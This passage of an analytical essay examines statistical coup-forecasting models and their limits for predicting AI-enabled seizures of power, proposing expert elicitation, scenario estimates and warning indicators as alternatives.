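| Cebotari and colleagues, coup attempts | Growth, inflation, poverty, inequality, age of the population, governance, conflict, past coups | AUC of 0.88, 2020–2022 |

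The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one country that had a coup attempt and one that did not, the model would give the first country the higher score 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The two AUC figures come from different years, so they do not show that the IMF's model is better.

Nine of the ten countries that had coup attempts in the IMF's test period were among the 25 that its model rated most at risk; the exception was Myanmar. Cebotari and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies more on lasting differences between countries than on events that change from year to year. The IMF did not publish its high-risk forecasts for countries that had not had a coup, because such forecasts are politically sensitive, so outsiders cannot check which countries the model wrongly rated as high-risk.

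### Which predictors hold up?

Researchers have proposed about a hundred possible causes of coups, and it is easy to make one look important by choosing which others to test alongside it. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 of them in more than three million regressions, using monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Every regression included seven common factors, plus up to three of the others. The paper treated a factor as robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

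Most factors failed the test, but Gassebner and colleagues stress that it is very strict and that failing it does not prove a factor irrelevant. Among those that passed, slow economic growth, earlier coups, strikes, purges, government crises and repression are associated with a higher risk of a coup, and secure property rights and democratic neighbours with a lower one. Income and democracy failed, although Londregan and Poole had put poverty at the centre of the coup trap. The characteristics of the military also failed, including the ways rulers try to protect themselves from their armies.

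The student project from the London School of Economics reached almost the opposite conclusion about the military. In its data from 1980 to 2024, the army's influence in government was more than six times as important as the next most important variable. A coup in the previous five years added about ten percentage points to a country's predicted risk. Economic conditions mattered less than the students had expected, and they mattered mainly because a government short of money may fail to pay its soldiers.

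The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Armies that already share in government have often staged a coup before, so their influence partly reflects past coups. Gassebner and colleagues control for earlier coups and compare countries within the same region, which leaves less variation for any military variable to explain. A variable can also help a great deal in ranking countries by coup risk without having an independent effect.

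The project's oddest finding is that stronger judicial constraints on the executive are associated with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that ruling groups may use courts as weapons, but courts that the ruler controls should score low on a good measure of judicial constraints. Another possible explanation is that, among countries with equally influential armies, leaders restrained by the courts have fewer means of crushing plotters. Neither explanation has been tested. Strong courts should protect a country against a takeover by its leader, as they did after Yoon declared martial law. A model of AI-enabled coups would therefore need to treat soldiers' coups and leaders' takeovers separately, as Svolik did, or the opposing effects of strong courts could cancel out.

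The project completely missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the riots in Brazil two years later. The students say that a model built on lasting conditions cannot detect a crisis driven by rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms. Whether these events count as misses also depends on the data. The students used the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois that includes attempts by people outside the state. Under Powell and Thyne's narrower definition, a riot by a president's supporters would not normally count as a coup attempt, so failing to predict one would not be an error.

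These results come from a master's degree project, and LSE's summary of it gives no overall accuracy score. The project's authors call the model a screening tool. Its failure to flag trouble in the United States and Brazil is still the most relevant result for AI, because a similar model would probably rate both countries as safe even if their leaders acquired AI that could replace reluctant officials.

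### Why most alerts are wrong

Coup attempts are so rare that even a good model produces mostly false alarms. If four of 170 countries have coup attempts in a given year, a model that catches 80% of the attempts and wrongly flags 10% of the other countries would flag about three countries correctly and 17 wrongly. Only about one in six of its alerts would be right.

The alerts would still be useful, because a flagged country would have a 16% chance of a coup attempt that year, compared with about 2% for the average country. Whether 17 false alarms are too many depends on how people respond to them. An embassy could easily review its evacuation plan after each one, but a president could not safely arrest his generals each time.

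The models' published scores suggest that this example is, if anything, generous to them. Predictive Heuristics also measured how often the 2020 model's warnings of coup attempts were right, averaged over stricter and looser warning thresholds. The average was about 5%, against 1.2% for random guessing. This is consistent with the AUC of 0.81, because a model can rank countries well and still place far more safe countries than dangerous ones near the top of its list.

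AI-enabled coups would be even harder to forecast if they were rarer than ordinary ones. If there were one attempt worldwide every five years, a model with the same accuracy would give about 100 false alarms for each correct one. It would also take decades to find out whether the model caught 80% of attempts.

### Could forecasters add AI as a variable?

AI would mainly affect a plotter's chance of success, so a forecaster would want a variable measuring how much AI improved that chance in each country. No such measure exists, but there are four obvious substitutes.

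| Candidate variable | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI readiness, such as the index from the consultancy Oxford Insights | Plans and skills for using AI, the local technology sector, data and infrastructure | Whose instructions the government's AI follows |
| The United Nations' E-Government Development Index | Online services, telecommunications and education | Who holds administrative rights, and whether there is a fallback |
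| Military automation, such as purchases of armed drones | Equipment that an army owns | Whether the equipment needs a crew that could refuse |
| Access to frontier systems, such as computing power or the models on sale | What people in a country can use | The gap between plotters and those who might stop them |

Estonia and the United Arab Emirates show the problem with these indices. The United Nations puts both in its highest group for e-government. But Estonia spreads control of its data among many bodies, while the Emirates is bringing its federal AI agents on to one platform. The index scores the quality of services, which may be equally good under either design.

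AI readiness indices have a similar weakness, because they average across a whole country while a coup plot depends on what a few people control. A government with a national AI strategy, many engineers and strong data protection rules would score well, although some of those things might help a plotter and others might stop one. A country could also score badly even though its presidential guard had bought a capable surveillance system from abroad.

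Adding these variables to an existing model could produce a misleading answer. Countries with good digital services are mostly rich and stable, and have few coups, so the model would probably associate digitisation with safety. Ward and Beger's 2020 model already includes mobile phones and internet use, and any link between them and coups could reflect wealth. A forecaster who treated that association as causal might advise fragile states to put all their payments on one system as quickly as possible.

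Comparing countries would also reveal little about the effect of an open model, because it becomes available to download almost everywhere on the same day. Gassebner and colleagues, like many researchers, adjust for changes common to the whole world in each decade. This usually removes irrelevant trends, but it would also remove much of the effect of a worldwide improvement in AI.

The IMF's model can account for the same shock doing more harm in some countries than in others. Cebotari and colleagues found that weak growth raised the risk of a coup more where people were poor or institutions weak. In countries with strong foundations, the risk hardly responded to shocks. This does not show that AI would also have little effect there, because their data covered shocks such as recessions and inflation. These may give people more reason to stage a coup but, unlike AI, do not reduce the number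 of helpers they need.

### What do zero events tell us?

No dataset records an AI-enabled coup, so a forecasting model has no cases from which to estimate AI's effect. Goldstone and colleagues chose their model's four inputs using data on 117 outbreaks of instability. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events for each variable, so including even one AI variable would take around ten AI-enabled coups. Testing whether AI is more dangerous in fragile states than in democracies would take more.

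A record with no AI-enabled coups puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. For example, researchers might observe 400 country-years, equivalent to 170 countries for a little over two years, without an AI-enabled coup. If every country had the same yearly risk *p*, and each year was independent, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^400. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so by the usual statistical standard, any yearly rate up to about 0.75% would be consistent with the record.

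A yearly rate of 0.75% per country would mean more than one AI-enabled coup a year across 170 countries, and a 14% chance of one in a single country over 20 years. It is also higher than Svolik's estimate of 0.5% for the yearly risk of a successful coup in an older democracy.

The limit is even looser for the countries that develop frontier systems. Four years of observing the United States and China give only eight country-years, and seeing no coups in that time is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 31%. Nobody thinks the risk has been that high, but that belief rests on other evidence, such as the obstacles to automating an army.

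Adding more years of data does not help much if AI was too weak to matter in those years. The absence of AI-enabled coups in 2015, for example, is no evidence about the risk of one in 2030. Estimates of that risk should include only years in which plotters had capable enough AI, and forecasters disagree about whether there have been any.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI-enabled coup. Using a chatbot to draft the first broadcast would not be enough. If a colonel had used software to find the president, screen his fellow officers and run the ministries afterwards, whether the coup counted would depend on how many people the software had replaced. Press reports rarely contain that kind of detail. For example, they left Claude's role in the capture of Maduro uncertain.

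### What could forecasters do instead?

Forecasters could use expert elicitation, which means asking people for probabilities in a structured way and combining the answers. Governments relied on expert judgement for most of the period since the Second World War. According to the United States Institute of Peace, they turned to statistical models partly because experts had failed to foresee major events. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts struggled to do better than specialists from other fields. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that they also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when forecasting changes of leader, and that their accuracy fell as the events became more distant.

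Some forecasters do much better. Lecture slides from Parus Analytics put the accuracy of "superforecasters", people with consistently good records, at about 80% to 85%, similar to the Task Force's models. But most of their forecasts covered the next six to 12 months, so they soon found out whether they were right. Nobody can build up a record like that on AI-enabled coups. For example, there may never be a clear point at which someone can score the November 2026 estimates of extreme power concentration.

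Experts could first make forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether an army will deploy armed robots that need no crew, or whether a legislature will require military AI to refuse certain orders. Researchers could then give more weight to the coup risk estimates of the most accurate forecasters. Skill at forecasting purchases and laws might not carry over to forecasting coups, but it would be better evidence of whose estimates to trust than professional reputation.

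Forecasters can also use scenarios, dividing the risk into steps and estimating each one under stated assumptions. Suppose that, in an imaginary country, there is a 50% chance that AI capable enough to enable a coup exists in a given year. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the country has deployed it where a plotter could use it, then a 5% chance that someone tries, and then a 30% chance that nobody stops them. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.15%. Doubling all four figures would raise the risk to 2.4%, or 16 times as much.

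No one knows any of these probabilities to within a factor of two, so the total is a poor forecast. The calculation is more useful for comparing policies. For example, a rule that halved the chance of dangerous deployment would halve the total, whatever the other probabilities were. However, the steps are not independent, because one event, such as a war, could raise several of the probabilities at once.

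Forecasters should estimate coup risk separately for different situations, such as peace and war, and for AI that only assists officials and AI that can use force. The estimates would be most credible where they started from an ordinary coup model. For a fragile state, the IMF's model could supply the existing risk, and experts would need to estimate only what AI might add. For an established democracy, the existing figure provides so little information about AI's effect that nearly all of the answer would come from assumptions.

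Observers can also watch for changes that would make a seizure of power easier. They can do this without estimating the probability of a coup, but they need to look for different signs in different states.

| Kind of state | Signs to watch for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | Military or administrative AI answers to the leader's office alone; the leader dismisses the inspectors who audit it | Simpler management, or an ordinary dispute over appointments |
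| Single-party state | The leader's office takes sole control of monitoring systems that several agencies used to share | A campaign against corruption |
| Fragile state | The presidential guard gets its own drones or surveillance unit; the army takes over payment or identity systems | A real war against insurgents |
| Country with a frontier developer | Companies keep their best models private for longer; government contracts drop limits on surveillance or the use of force | Caution about releasing a dangerous model, or a military emergency |

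The LSE students suggest that one way to notice such changes in a country that normally looks safe is to compare its current risk with its past risk. They use a z-score, which is how many standard deviations a value is from its average. In 2024 Haiti's predicted probability of a coup was about 0.3, which they considered fairly low, but its z-score was 1.57. They report that a coup followed within weeks.

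This is a single example, chosen after the event, which was presumably the gang uprising that forced Prime Minister Ariel Henry to resign. Powell and Thyne would not count that as a coup, because the gangs were outside the state. A z-score of 1.57 is also not very unusual. If scores followed a bell curve, about nine of the project's 150 countries would be at least that far above their own average in any year. Nor can a score of 0.3 be a literal probability, because it is more than ten times the share of countries that have a coup attempt in a typical year.

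Comparing each country with its own past is still a good idea for AI. An established democracy will always look safe next to Niger, so a ranking of countries would miss a dangerous change in its institutions. V-Dem's score for the United States, for instance, fell sharply in 2025 from a high starting point. Tracking who controls a government's AI over time could similarly show whether control was moving into fewer hands, even if the country's AI readiness score kept rising.

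Outsiders would have trouble collecting such records. Contracts, budgets and laws are public in many democracies, but a ruling party can move a monitoring system between offices without announcing it. A government could also avoid the signs it knew observers were watching for. The indicators would be most reliable where courts, auditors and journalists could demand the information, which is also where a plot is already hardest to hide.

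Forecasters could also learn from plots that fail. The Cline Center's registry covers 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt and 408 were unsuccessful attempts. If researchers began to record what part AI played in every new case, including the many where it played none, the first useful evidence might come from the trial of plotters caught by the police. Governments sometimes invent plots, so researchers would need court records or seized computers rather than a minister's announcement.
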